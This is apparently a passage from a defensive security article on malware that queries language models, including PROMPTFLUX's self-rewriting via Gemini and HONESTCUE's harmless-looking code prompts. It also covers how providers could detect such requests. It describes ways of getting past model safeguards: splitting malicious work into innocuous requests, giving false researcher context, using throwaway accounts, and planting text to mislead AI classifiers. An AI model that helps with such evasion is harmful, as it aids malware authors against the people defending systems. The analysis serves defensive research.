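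A search of VirusTotal can find only files that someone has uploaded, which probably biases the results toward experiments. Researchers upload their own proofs of concept, and developers upload programs that an antivirus product has wrongly blocked, while a spying group tries to keep its tools out of public repositories. Unit 42's later collection of AI-enabled malware also consisted overwhelmingly of proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' submissions. Searching a repository therefore can't replace reports like the ones that led CERT-UA to LAMEHUG.

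### CAIRN, a wider search without the files

On 22 September 2026, Talos released a toolkit that extends the SentinelLABS approach beyond keys and prompts. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how the toolkit searches metadata, information that a repository has already extracted about each file. The metadata includes text from inside the file, the names that antivirus products have given it, and its behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated computer where researchers run suspicious programs). Analysts can search a large collection quickly and safely without downloading or running the malware themselves.

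CAIRN has up to 24 filters for finding candidates. One searches for the internet addresses of model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. Another looks for Python programs that use common AI libraries. A third looks for the names of tools and file types for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, which could catch malware that never contacts a provider. A fourth looks for the format a model uses to trigger actions in a program, when it appears alongside terms for offensive capabilities.

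The sandbox data can reveal a provider's address that a search of file contents misses. A program can encrypt the address in its file, but the address becomes visible when the program looks it up or connects to it. Malware that waits for an operator, or stops because it suspects that it is in a sandbox, may never do either during the sandbox run.

CAIRN also treats text aimed at AI analysis tools as evidence in its own right, and has a filter for it. Text designed to mislead a classifier has to be readable by the classifier, so an ordinary text search can find it too. Defenders can also search for known examples that have been copied into other malware. According to Help Net Security, Talos traced one such text to a named red-team instructor and found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild.

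The toolkit then applies YARA rules in three tiers. A Tier 1 match means only that a file contains something related to AI, such as a provider's address. Tier 2 requires combinations that suggest the program uses AI for an attack, and Tier 3 is for confirmed malware families. As in the worked example above, each tier filters out false alarms from the one before. An address is a weaker clue than a key because any program that supports a provider's model may contain one, so the later tiers have more false alarms to filter out.

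Even a malicious file that contains a model provider's address may not use a model. Researchers at Akamai, a network and security company, found one such file while hunting for new uses of language models in malware. They expected it to generate code with a model, but it only imitated a model's API. An analyst has to confirm that the program sends a request to a real model and uses the answer.

Fetterman also defines the malware more broadly than SentinelLABS did. CAIRN's "AI-integrated malware" includes programs that use a model and programs that attack AI systems or steal credentials for them. Its counts, like Unit 42's, are therefore not counts of LLM-enabled malware.

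The first find Talos published is CLOSEDQUORUM, a 16.4 MB Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It sends requests to four models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, and has each one choose the next step from a fixed menu. The options include stealing data, injecting code into another program and setting the malware to restart after a reboot. The program carries out the most popular choice. In a tie, DeepSeek's answer takes priority, then Qwen's, Mistral's and Gemini's. Fetterman calls it the first publicly documented Windows implant to leave such decisions to commercial models, without needing orders from a person or a dedicated C2 server.

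The SentinelLABS key rule would have missed CLOSEDQUORUM because the copy Talos examined had placeholders instead of API keys, and its four models come from neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. CAIRN's wider range of clues is a clear improvement for samples like this. The missing keys and a dummy address for stolen data also kept Talos from seeing the program work from start to finish, so its analysts confirmed the decision loop by reading the code. The sample could be an unfinished project or a template to be filled in with a customer's details, and it provides no evidence of an attack.

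### How brittle this malware is

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro call the dependence on hard-coded keys and prompts a fundamental flaw in much current LLM-enabled malware. OffSeq's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, a threat-database entry that summarizes the SentinelLABS research, uses the phrase "potential brittleness". Having a model write part of the malware makes it adaptable but also brittle, because it can't get that part without a working key and a usable prompt. Red Hot Cyber's *First malware with integrated GPT-4 discovered* calls this a paradox and says the malware loses much of its effectiveness without the key and prompt.

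A program with an embedded API key is easy to find, because the key has a recognisable format, and easy to disable, because the provider can revoke the key. But malware can be easy to find without being easy to disable. LAMEHUG's many tokens made it harder to disable but easier to find for anyone searching for Hugging Face tokens. PromptLock has no provider's key to revoke, but searchers can still find it by its prompts.

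The hunt is weak evidence for how common the flaw is, because a search for keys and prompts would miss malware that hid them better, however much of it existed. LAMEHUG is stronger evidence because it was discovered through a phishing report and turned out to contain both keys and prompts. It shows that even a state-backed group made this mistake, at least in 2025.

SentinelLABS expected attackers to adapt, and the programs that Talos described in 2026 suggest how they might do so. VOLTA-AUTODOXER encrypts its API key and tries two other models if Claude refuses or gives a thin reply. CLOSEDQUORUM uses models from four providers to make decisions, so if one provider acted against it, the other three models might still choose its next step.

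Their developers have done less to remove the dependence on prompts. VOLTA-AUTODOXER still gives the model a fixed role and instructions, and CLOSEDQUORUM's menu is the same each time. Prompts are easy to encode, as a LAMEHUG variant showed, but the program has to contain them or get them from somewhere. Searching for prompts therefore looks like the better long-term choice among the SentinelLABS methods for defenders to build on. Searching for key patterns takes little effort and can still catch careless developers.

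The effect of revoking an API key depends on how much of the attack needs the model. MalTerminal relies on GPT-4 to write its ransomware, so without a working key it can only show a menu. VOLTA-AUTODOXER uses a model only to assess data it has already stolen. If the customer supplies no OpenRouter key, it skips the assessment and still sends the stolen profile over Telegram.

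## PROMPTFLUX: self-rewriting malware and Google's response

PROMPTFLUX uses a language model to disguise itself, whereas LAMEHUG and MalTerminal use one to produce commands or attack code. Its author wanted Gemini to keep rewriting the program so that a signature written for one copy would not match the next. Google's analysts identified it in early June 2025, while it was still unfinished, and published their findings in November.

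Google's team found PROMPTFLUX in much the same way as SentinelLABS found MalTerminal. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the team was scanning VirusTotal uploads for code that contacts Gemini, the Google model that PROMPTFLUX depends on. The team also saw the malware's author upload updated versions, probably to check whether antivirus products would detect them. VirusTotal, which Google owns, is convenient for this because it runs each file through dozens of scanners.

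### What the program did

PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that puts other software on a computer. It is written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. Windows runs VBScript directly from its source code, so a script can read its own code, send it to a model and save the reply as a new working program.

The victim opens what looks like an installer. One file name suggested a screen recorder. The script unpacks and runs a decoy installer, and saves a copy of itself in the Startup folder so that Windows runs the copy whenever the user logs in. It also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Google Threat Intelligence Group didn't link the script to a known group, but thought the variety of lures was typical of financially motivated criminals who aren't selective about their victims.

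PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini through a module called "Thinking Robot". The module periodically sends a request with a hard-coded API key and a prompt for VBScript code that would help it evade antivirus software, with instructions to return only code. It then saves the reply to thinking_robot_log.txt in the computer's temporary files folder.

This version only wrote the new code to a log. The author had commented out AttemptToUpdateSelf, the program's function for updating itself, by marking its lines as notes for Windows to skip. Programmers often do this with unfinished features. The log would have allowed the author to read Gemini's suggestions before letting the program run them. Google's analysts took the function and the log together as clear evidence that the author wanted to create malware that changes over time.

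Another version replaced "Thinking Robot" with a function called "Thinging", which was supposed to have Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. The prompt gave Gemini the role of an expert in VBScript obfuscation and required each new version to include the original decoy payload, the API key and all the code needed for the next rewrite. It is unclear whether this version ever produced a working copy of itself.

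Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that PROMPTFLUX, in its current state, could not compromise a victim's network or device. The analysts cited its unfinished features and a mechanism that limited calls to Gemini. The limit suggests that someone was testing the malware on their own machine and trying to stay within their quota.

### What had to stay the same

Defenders can use the three things that each hourly copy had to include, because the program couldn't continue the cycle without a key and the code to use it. How useful they are depends on where the defender is monitoring.

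| Constant part | Search of stored files | Endpoint detection | Google, as the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Finds it if the new copy leaves it readable | May see it while the script runs | Receives it with every request |
| Decoy payload | Finds it if the new copy stores it in the same form | Sees the installer when the script unpacks and runs it | Probably receives it as part of the source code |
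| Code and prompt for the next rewrite | Finds the prompt if its wording survives | Sees the result, a new script in the Startup folder | Receives the prompt each time |

A file search is the weakest of the three. The new copy must contain the key, but the rewrite is meant to make the program harder to read, so Gemini might well disguise the key or the prompt. A plain-text search for the key would then miss that copy. If the decoy is a genuine installer that the malware's author borrowed, a signature for it will also match on computers where people installed the real product. A rule that requires both an installer and a reference to Gemini in the same script would give fewer false alarms than a rule for either alone.

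Endpoint security tools can detect PROMPTFLUX by its behaviour. No matter how Gemini rewords the program, the script still has to contact Google, write another script to the Startup folder and run an installer. To spread, it must also copy itself to other drives. Very few legitimate scripts do all of this, and even fewer do it every hour. Windows also lets antivirus products inspect a script's contents as it runs, through the Antimalware Scan Interface, which can reveal text that the stored file hides. The log file would identify the early version immediately, but the author could easily change its name.

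David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, said that such malware isn't particularly harder to detect and that its connection to Google could even reveal it. *AI Autopsy* (O’Flaherty, 2025) quotes him as calling a Gemini request "a distinct signal" on a network where nobody uses Gemini. In many offices somebody does use Gemini, but even there a request from the Windows program that runs VBScript files is suspicious, because most users reach Gemini through a browser or a modern development tool.

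Google was best placed to observe the malware, at least in principle. The malware could disguise its API key in the file, but it had to send the real key with each request or Google's servers would reject the request. The hourly version presumably also had to send its current source code each time, because Gemini needs a program's code to rewrite it. If so, Google received a complete copy of the malware every hour and sent back the next one. Google could have computed the new copy's hash before the victim's computer saved the file, provided the script saved the reply unchanged.

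The traffic would also have grown as the malware spread. One infected computer makes 24 requests a day, which is not unusual, but a thousand would make 24,000, all with the same key and nearly the same prompt, and would probably hit providers' per-account limits.

None of this shows that Google's monitoring of Gemini detected the requests. Axios describes a search of uploaded files, and Google hasn't published any account of finding the program first through its logs.

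### What Google did

Google responded in two stages, first disabling "the assets associated with this activity". Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't list these assets, but elsewhere in its report it describes disabling attackers' projects and accounts, and a Gemini key belongs to a project. Sancho told O'Flaherty that Google had already disabled the API keys, so new infections were ineffective. He doesn't work for Google, and he was describing several malware families as if they all used Gemini, but his account is probably right for PROMPTFLUX.

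The hourly rewriting made the program unusually vulnerable to having its API key cancelled. Each copy passed the same key to the next, so cancelling it would stop every descendant from rewriting itself. Copies already on a computer could still start at login and copy themselves to other drives, since neither needs a model. But they would keep their latest form, so an ordinary hash or signature would continue to match them.

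Google DeepMind then used what the analysts had learned to strengthen Gemini and the classifiers that check its requests and replies for harm. Google's stated aim was for the model to refuse to help with such attacks. These changes could do more than disabling an account, because they should also hinder other criminals who try a similar attack with a new API key.

It is hard to say how much further, because Google hasn't published how many requests PROMPTFLUX made, how many Gemini answered, or when between June and November it disabled the assets. It also hasn't published refusal rates from before and after the change. A simple test would be to send the old and new models the original prompts, reworded versions of them, and legitimate requests to obfuscate code, which some companies do to protect their products. Without figures like these, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini now refuses the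 underlying request or only the original wording, or how many honest developers it also refuses.

Google also used almost the same sentences about disabling assets and strengthening the model for several unrelated cases in the report, including Iranian and North Korean hackers who used Gemini as a research assistant. The wording seems to describe standard procedure, so even if it is accurate, it gives little evidence of what changed because of PROMPTFLUX.

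The PROMPTFLUX prompts were also relatively easy to refuse, because "Thinking Robot" openly requested help evading antivirus software. HONESTCUE, a later program, sent prompts that looked harmless. The improvements apply only to Google's models. Billy Leonard, a technical lead in the threat intelligence group, told Axios that Google can add safeguards to Gemini, but his team worries about hackers who download open models and weaken the safeguards.

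### The dispute over significance

The November report presented PROMPTFLUX as an "early and significant indicator" of how criminals would use AI. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, conceded to O'Flaherty that most of the malware in the report was experimental, but called it "a step forward from hypothetical" and expected it to become practical soon.

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, thought companies were exaggerating the importance of what he called "AI slop malware". In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Hacker News (2025), he said that the prompt relied on knowledge of antivirus evasion that Gemini lacks. He also objected that nothing ensured a new copy would work or differ from the old one, and that the self-modification function wasn't in use.

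Google had reported the last point itself, so there was no disagreement about the facts. The other points are about whether the idea would work if somebody finished it.

Malware that changes its own code is decades old. Earlier programs used an engine that applied fixed rules, such as renaming variables, reordering independent steps or adding instructions that do nothing. Each rule changes how the code looks but not what it does, so the new copy should work as well as the old one. PROMPTFLUX replaced the engine with a request to a model, which is far easier to write but doesn't ensure that the new copy will still work.

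Hutchins's objection about differences seems the weakest. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two rewrites of a long program are unlikely to be identical, and any difference defeats hash-based detection. But a different file isn't necessarily harder to detect. The program had no way to get information about which antivirus product had caught the previous copy or why, so Gemini's changes would have been guesses. The malware's author could get that information from VirusTotal, but only by uploading the file, where Google could find it.

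His objection about working copies is much stronger, because errors accumulate. If each rewrite has a probability q of working and a broken copy ends the chain, the probability of surviving n rewrites is qⁿ. If 99% of rewrites worked, malware that rewrote itself every hour would have a 79% chance of lasting a day and an 18% chance of lasting a week. At 95%, those chances would fall to 29% and almost zero.

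These rates are hypothetical, but a model could fail at this task in many ways. It has to reproduce a long random key exactly, since one wrong character makes the key useless. It also has to reproduce the encoded installer, which could exceed the model's maximum reply length. A malware author could fix much of this by having ordinary code handle the constant parts and test each copy. A criminal with thousands of infected computers might also accept losing most of them. But as Google described it, PROMPTFLUX relied on the prompt to keep the copies working.

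Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, also told O'Flaherty that PROMPTFLUX doesn't work. He based this on Hutchins's post, so his assessment isn't a second independent analysis. O'Flaherty says the post has since been partly redacted, but doesn't say which part.

Other commentators were more alarmed. In ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware*, Nick Tausek of Swimlane said that malware that can adapt to its surroundings would create "massive problems" for security teams. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam argued that signature-based detection may not keep up and that defenders need to look for anomalous behaviour. Both companies sell security software, and Exabeam's looks for anomalies. Kirkwood's advice is still reasonable, but PROMPTFLUX is poor evidence for it because nobody has shown that a rewritten copy evaded signature detection.

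Google's own wording contributed to the alarm. The report's summary says that attackers are deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations, and that PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) obfuscate their own code and generate malicious functions on demand. Of the two, only PROMPTFLUX was designed to rewrite itself, and unlike LAMEHUG, it wasn't in active operations. A reader could easily conclude from the summary that self-rewriting malware was already attacking people. A short announcement from Google (2025) on the same day was more careful in describing attackers as "experimenting" with such operations, but it also listed malware that changes its code while it runs among the things Google had observed.

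Google's analysts don't seem to have answered Hutchins directly. Their closest reply is that they never claimed the program was already dangerous. Leonard told Axios that the findings were not "the sky is falling". In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental malware of this kind, though it still called the malware an early indicator. Hultquist wrote in that month's *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers "experiment and slowly incorporate AI into their operations", which is much milder than the November summary.

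The forecast has so far held up better for AI in general than for self-rewriting malware. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed malware that uses AI for obfuscation, and PROMPTFLUX was the only entry under "dynamic modification". (The accompanying text describes HONESTCUE as requesting VBScript code to modify itself, but this is probably a mix-up with PROMPTFLUX, since the February report has HONESTCUE requesting C# code to download other malware.) By September, Google had shifted its focus to AI agents that scan for weaknesses and steal credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google's analysts on "a gradual maturation of tradecraft". According to Hindustan Times, Hultquist commented on a Google report about such agents, saying attackers were still mostly exploiting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster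 and on a larger scale.

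## HONESTCUE: telling malware's requests from those of ordinary applications

Unlike PROMPTFLUX's, HONESTCUE's prompts to Gemini could have come from any programmer. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the program in September 2025 and described it in February 2026. The group thought people would be unlikely to judge its prompt malicious without knowing that malware had sent it. To recognise a program like this, a provider also has to look at the account, the network addresses and any similar requests.

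### A downloader with its main part missing

HONESTCUE fetches another piece of malware and starts it. Most downloaders contain the code for this, but HONESTCUE requests it from Gemini with a hard-coded prompt and receives a program in C#, a language widely used on Windows. It passes the text to CSharpCodeProvider, a legitimate part of Microsoft's .NET software, which compiles it to run in memory. This second stage then downloads the final malware. The malware's author stored some of those files on the chat service Discord's servers.

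Google published three of the prompts. One is for a program that prints a greeting, presumably to test the connection. Another is for a program that downloads a file, saves it in the temporary folder and runs it. The third is for a program that loads the download straight into memory, so nothing is written to disk.

Google's analysts think this design is meant to hinder both network detection and analysis of the file. The file lacks the code that would give it away, and the computer connects only to Google and then Discord, both well-known companies. But the evasion is incomplete, because with the prompt that uses the temporary folder, the final malware ends up on the disk, where a scanner can check it. CSharpCodeProvider also normally starts Microsoft's C# compiler as a separate process, which is unusual on a computer that nobody uses for programming.

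HONESTCUE's developer was probably one person or a small group. The samples, which differed slightly, came from a single VirusTotal user, who may have been testing which antivirus products would catch them. The user also submitted Discord bots, which the analysts took as a sign of limited skill. They found no link to a known group and thought the project was still a proof of concept.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group gave a conflicting description of HONESTCUE that nearly repeats what it had written about PROMPTFLUX in November 2025, so a mix-up is likely. The February description also includes the prompts.

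The February report doesn't mention any action against HONESTCUE's keys or accounts, although it mentions disabled assets in most of its other cases of Gemini misuse. Google may have disabled them without saying so. The report also describes finding samples of the malware rather than suspicious requests in Gemini's logs. HONESTCUE is therefore a useful test of what a provider could detect, but it isn't evidence that any provider has detected such malware from its requests.

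### Why reading prompts one at a time fails

Much ordinary software downloads a file and runs it. Installers fetch the latest version of a product this way, and games fetch their updates. If Gemini refused to write this code for HONESTCUE, it would also have to refuse the developers of those programs, because their requests can be identical.

The in-memory prompt is a little more suspicious, since legitimate programs have less reason to keep a download off the disk. But some do it to load plug-ins, and authorised security testers do it to imitate attackers. A model that refused every such request would therefore refuse some legitimate customers, and HONESTCUE's author could respond by going back to the version that uses the temporary folder.

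Attackers can also divide a suspicious project into harmless requests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who asked for coding help step by step after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests. The malware developer in OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) also spread the work across ChatGPT accounts, signing up with temporary email addresses and using each account for one conversation about one small improvement before abandoning it.

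OpenAI still found the accounts and banned them all, crediting its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". It doesn't explain the process, but no account had a long history, so OpenAI must have connected the accounts in some other way. In one conversation, the developer wanted to change the settings of Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, so that it would skip certain files. A classifier that reads single prompts could have caught that conversation and led investigators to the others, but HONESTCUE's published prompts contain nothing so suspicious.

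Extra context in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can make that context up. Google's February 2026 report quotes APT31, a hacking group based in China, introducing itself to Gemini as a security researcher.

A provider can learn more by comparing prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the clearest published example. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, could have come from any customer. But Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

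Requests from malware with a hard-coded prompt should be easier to group than the three companies' requests, because every copy sends the same words. They are harder to notice, though, because there are so few of them. The three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. HONESTCUE needs only one short program per infection, so even a thousand infected computers might send only a thousand requests.

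### Signals beyond the prompt

The table lists other signals a provider could use, though each also fits some legitimate application. "Inference" marks signals inferred from how such malware works, with no published example of a provider using them.

| Signal | Ordinary use that looks the same | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt from many addresses | An app that sends a fixed prompt from every customer's phone | Documented against distillation |
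| One key used from unrelated networks | A desktop program whose developer left the key in the file | Inference |
| Requests at fixed intervals | A news site's hourly summary | Inference; the documented signal is coordinated timing between accounts |
| Requests for code with no explanation | A coding assistant | Inference |
| New account or shared payment method | A student trying the service; a company paying for several teams | Shared payment documented against distillation; account age is an inference |
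| Link to a known bad account | Another person on the same university network | Documented against distillation and human misuse |
| Key or prompt recovered from a malware file | A researcher running the sample in a laboratory | Inference for keys and prompts; documented for other indicators |

The documented examples all involve people or companies misusing a model, not malware querying one by itself, as is usual in misuse reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), for example, describes an extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud and a criminal who sold AI-generated ransomware. The same methods should work on LLM-enabled malware, but its smaller volume could make them less effective.

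Comparing prompts across accounts can reveal a campaign even when each account sends few requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that 16,000 requests with the same extraction pattern came from over 4,000 users, or about four each, so a limit on requests per account would have missed them. Such comparisons can also work quickly. Google's systems recognised a similar campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini in real time.

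Most AI applications send the same instructions repeatedly, so repetition is weak evidence of malware. A recipe app may send identical instructions from a million phones, but it adds something different each time, such as the contents of the user's fridge. In HONESTCUE's prompts, little or nothing needs to vary except a download address. A legitimate developer who wanted the same short program every time would save the first answer and put it in the product, rather than pay to generate it again on every customer's computer. A prompt that never varies, requests code and arrives from hundreds of homes is therefore more suspicious than repetition alone. It could still be innocent, for example an automated check that the service is working or an exercise that a whole class copies from a tutorial. HONESTCUE's greeting prompt looks very much like such an exercise.

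A well-designed application keeps its API key on the developer's server and sends all its requests from there. If requests using one key come from home connections in twelve countries, somebody has probably distributed a program that contains the key. The program could be malware, but it could also come from a careless developer, like the thousands whose files turned up in SentinelLABS's search. The pattern is therefore better evidence of an exposed key than of criminal use. A provider could still warn the customer, since an exposed key is a problem in either case.

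Anthropic used network addresses differently, to link separate accounts to each other and to the companies behind them. An attacker can thwart both uses by sending all traffic through one relay. Google's May report recommends that providers analyse network data associated with API aggregators. But detecting an aggregator doesn't identify which of its users is running malware.

Regular timing may not help identify HONESTCUE's requests, since the malware has no reported timer and presumably queries Gemini when it runs. PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewriting would produce regular requests from each infected computer, but this is weak evidence because businesses also schedule hourly jobs. Anthropic instead relied on identical patterns and coordinated timing across accounts that it attributed to DeepSeek, which suggested that one operator was spreading work between them. Malware on unrelated victims' computers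 would not necessarily show such coordination, since people turn their computers on at different times.

HONESTCUE, like LAMEHUG, requests bare output that software can use directly, but so does every coding tool that inserts a model's answer into a file. Follow-up requests may be a more helpful signal. A programmer's first attempt often fails, and the programmer or the coding tool then sends the error back for correction. HONESTCUE's published prompts do not provide for this. An API key used to request code repeatedly, but never to fix an error, would be unusual for a coding assistant. This too is an inference, and the malware's author could add a correction step.

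The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods. This evidence is easy for a company that sells access to collect, because it needs billing records anyway. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Google saw UNC6201, a group linked to China, try to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. A new account that follows this pattern is worth reviewing, though some honest customers also cancel on the first day.

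Payment checks should hinder some attackers, since Google's analysts, quoted by Help Net Security, call the cost of premium models and computing power one of the primary barriers to criminal use of AI. HONESTCUE avoids most of that cost because a cheap model can write a short download program, so the malware's author may never need to enter a card number. A good account history doesn't rule out malware either, because the attacker may have stolen the account.

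**Links to known bad accounts.** OpenAI's reports often describe bans on whole clusters of accounts. *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI's case study of Russian-speaking malware developers, linked accounts to criminal groups because their users posted evidence of the activity in a Telegram channel for such groups. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also blocked new registrations after a scam operation in Cambodia, which implies that it had some way to recognise returning users.

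These links can also implicate innocent people. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Some of those customers may have thought they were buying a cheap subscription. A link to such a network is a reason to suspect an account, but not necessarily of running malware.

**Matches with outside evidence.** OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), another case study with the same title, covers Korean-language accounts. Indicators from the investigation overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions, which gave OpenAI outside evidence to help interpret the activity on its own service. For LLM-enabled malware, a provider could similarly look up a key or prompt that an analyst had found in a file. Google's action against PROMPTFLUX,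 which began with uploaded files, may have involved such a lookup.

A matching key is the strongest signal in the table, because a long random string won't appear in both places by chance. But it doesn't show that the account's owner is the attacker, and some of the requests may come from defenders. Splunk's researchers, for example, got replies from the model themselves when they studied LAMEHUG. Sandboxes that run uploaded samples could also send requests from several security companies' networks, making a program that has never infected anyone look widespread.

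A matching prompt is weaker evidence, especially once the prompt is public. Since February 2026, anyone could copy HONESTCUE's prompts from Google's report to see how Gemini responds to them. Exact matches from before then are much better evidence than later ones.

Of these signals, probably only the match with a file would have worked for HONESTCUE in its experimental stage, because one developer testing on a few machines doesn't produce prompts from hundreds of addresses or a cluster of accounts. Google had the file because the developer kept uploading it to VirusTotal.

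### Ten million keys and a hundred criminals

A provider searching its customers' keys has the same problem with false alarms as SentinelLABS had with its files, but on a much larger scale. Suppose malware uses 100 of a provider's 10 million active keys, and a detector flags 99% of the malware's keys and 0.1% of the others. The detector finds 99 of the malware's keys but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 100 is real.

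Now suppose the provider checks the flagged keys for a second, independent signal that detects 90% of malware and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. About 89 malware keys and 100 harmless ones remain. Nearly half the alerts are now real, but the provider misses ten more malware keys.

The improvement is easier to calculate with odds. At the start, the odds that a key belongs to malware are about 1 to 100,000. Each signal multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

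detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

The ratio is 99% ÷ 0.1% = 990 for the original detector and 90% ÷ 1% = 90 for the additional signal. Multiplying 1/100,000 by 990 and then by 90 gives about 0.89, or 89 malware keys for every 100 harmless ones. The additional signal makes the original detector's alerts usable, although it would be useless on its own because it would raise about 100,000 false alarms.

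This depends on the signals being independent, meaning that a harmless key flagged by one is no more likely than any other harmless key to trigger the other. Several signals in the table are not independent. For example, a desktop program with a fixed prompt and an embedded key will send the same prompt from many addresses and use one key from unrelated networks. If 30% of the falsely flagged keys triggered the second signal for reasons like this, 3,000 would remain instead of 100.

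| Check (hypothetical) | Malware keys left | Harmless keys left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Original detector | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| Plus an independent signal | 89 | About 100 | 47% |
| Plus a signal that shares its mistakes | 89 | About 3,000 | 3% |

A provider should therefore combine signals that have different causes. Repeated prompts are stronger evidence of malware when paired with a suspicious payment record than with scattered addresses. An ordinary developer's distributed app can produce both repeated prompts and scattered addresses, but it gives no particular reason to expect payment fraud. A match with a malware file is better still, since that evidence comes from outside the provider's service.

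A provider that ran the detector every day would keep flagging many of the same harmless applications, so it would need to record which ones it had already checked.

False alarms do the most harm if the provider cancels keys automatically. Using the original detector, it would cut off about 100 honest customers for each malware key. After both checks, it would cut off roughly one, which could still do serious harm if that customer runs a hospital's translation service. A sensible provider would probably slow the requests or contact the customer before cancelling a key on this evidence. It could act much faster on a key found in a confirmed malware file.

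The figure of 100 keys is invented, but the real number is probably small compared with the number of customers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Not all of them were running malware that queries Claude, and the study could include only accounts that Anthropic had caught, so it doesn't show how many malware keys a large provider has.

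The detection and false-alarm rates are even harder to estimate from published reports, because providers describe the accounts they caught and leave out the malware they missed and the customers they flagged by mistake. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. Companies also have reason to describe their methods only vaguely, since attackers can read the reports. The reports are decent evidence that providers can connect accounts and compare prompts, but they don't show how well this would work on a small malware campaign.

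### Privacy, retention and resold access

To compare prompts over time, a provider has to store them, or data derived from them, and have permission to use them for this purpose. Prompts can contain medical notes, contracts and unreleased source code, so business customers want limits on who can read them and for how long. These limits differ between providers, and often between one provider's consumer and business services.

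Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and replies after it has answered. An automatic classifier can still check each prompt as it arrives, but HONESTCUE's prompts get past it because their wording is harmless. The provider can't compare a prompt with earlier ones, or search for it later when an analyst finds the same words in a malware file. It normally still has billing records and some information about when and from where the customer used the service, so it could investigate the account without seeing the requests.

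A provider could compromise by keeping only a hash of each prompt. Identical prompts have identical hashes, so the provider could count how many addresses sent the same prompt without storing the text. It could also hash a prompt found in a malware file and check for a match. This would suit a hard-coded prompt, but any change to the wording, even a different download address, would prevent a match. Some zero-retention contracts might not permit keeping hashes, and doing so for this purpose is not a documented practice.

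Criminals would have trouble getting such a contract, because providers usually approve these customers individually. But a criminal who steals an approved customer's key may also get that customer's privacy protections.

Ordinary retention periods can also be too short. Google first saw HONESTCUE in September and published its description about five months later. If an analyst at another company recognised an old sample from that description, a provider that kept prompts for 30 days could cancel the key but could no longer read what the malware had sent in September. Providers can reduce this problem by searching their logs as soon as somebody finds a sample, rather than waiting for the public report.

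Cloud platforms divide the evidence further. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, Amazon has the account and payment details, and what Anthropic can see depends on the arrangement between the two companies. A campaign that uses several access routes may look like several small customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts across multiple routes, and that the variety made them harder to recognise as one operation.

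OpenAI had to work with third-party providers to stop accounts in the July campaign that sent requests through those providers' services. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's next step is to give partner-hosted models the same protections as its own products, so partner-hosted models apparently had weaker protections at the time. Defenders therefore can't assume that a safeguard announced for a model applies everywhere customers can buy it.

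Unofficial resale is worse because the reseller has no interest in helping. Hindustan Times reports that Google's November 2026 threat report describes the sale of unauthorised model access through underground proxy services. Tom's Hardware, citing Anthropic's September report, says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, and a handful from an infected computer would hardly stand out among them.

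Attackers also move between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly banned people who appeared to be using several models, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports the same of a Chinese influence operator. Each company may therefore have only part of the record. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, and OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Prompts from malware would be especially suitable for sharing because they come from the attacker's file, not a customer's private conversation. They would also probably stay the same if HONESTCUE's author replaced Gemini with another company's model, which would be fairly easy.

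## PROMPTSPY: what revoking a key achieves

When a provider recognises requests from malware, the obvious response is to revoke the API key. PROMPTSPY is a backdoor that gives its operators continuing access to infected Android phones. Its developers prepared for revocation by letting the operators use that access to send a phone a new Gemini key without reinstalling anything.

### What ESET found

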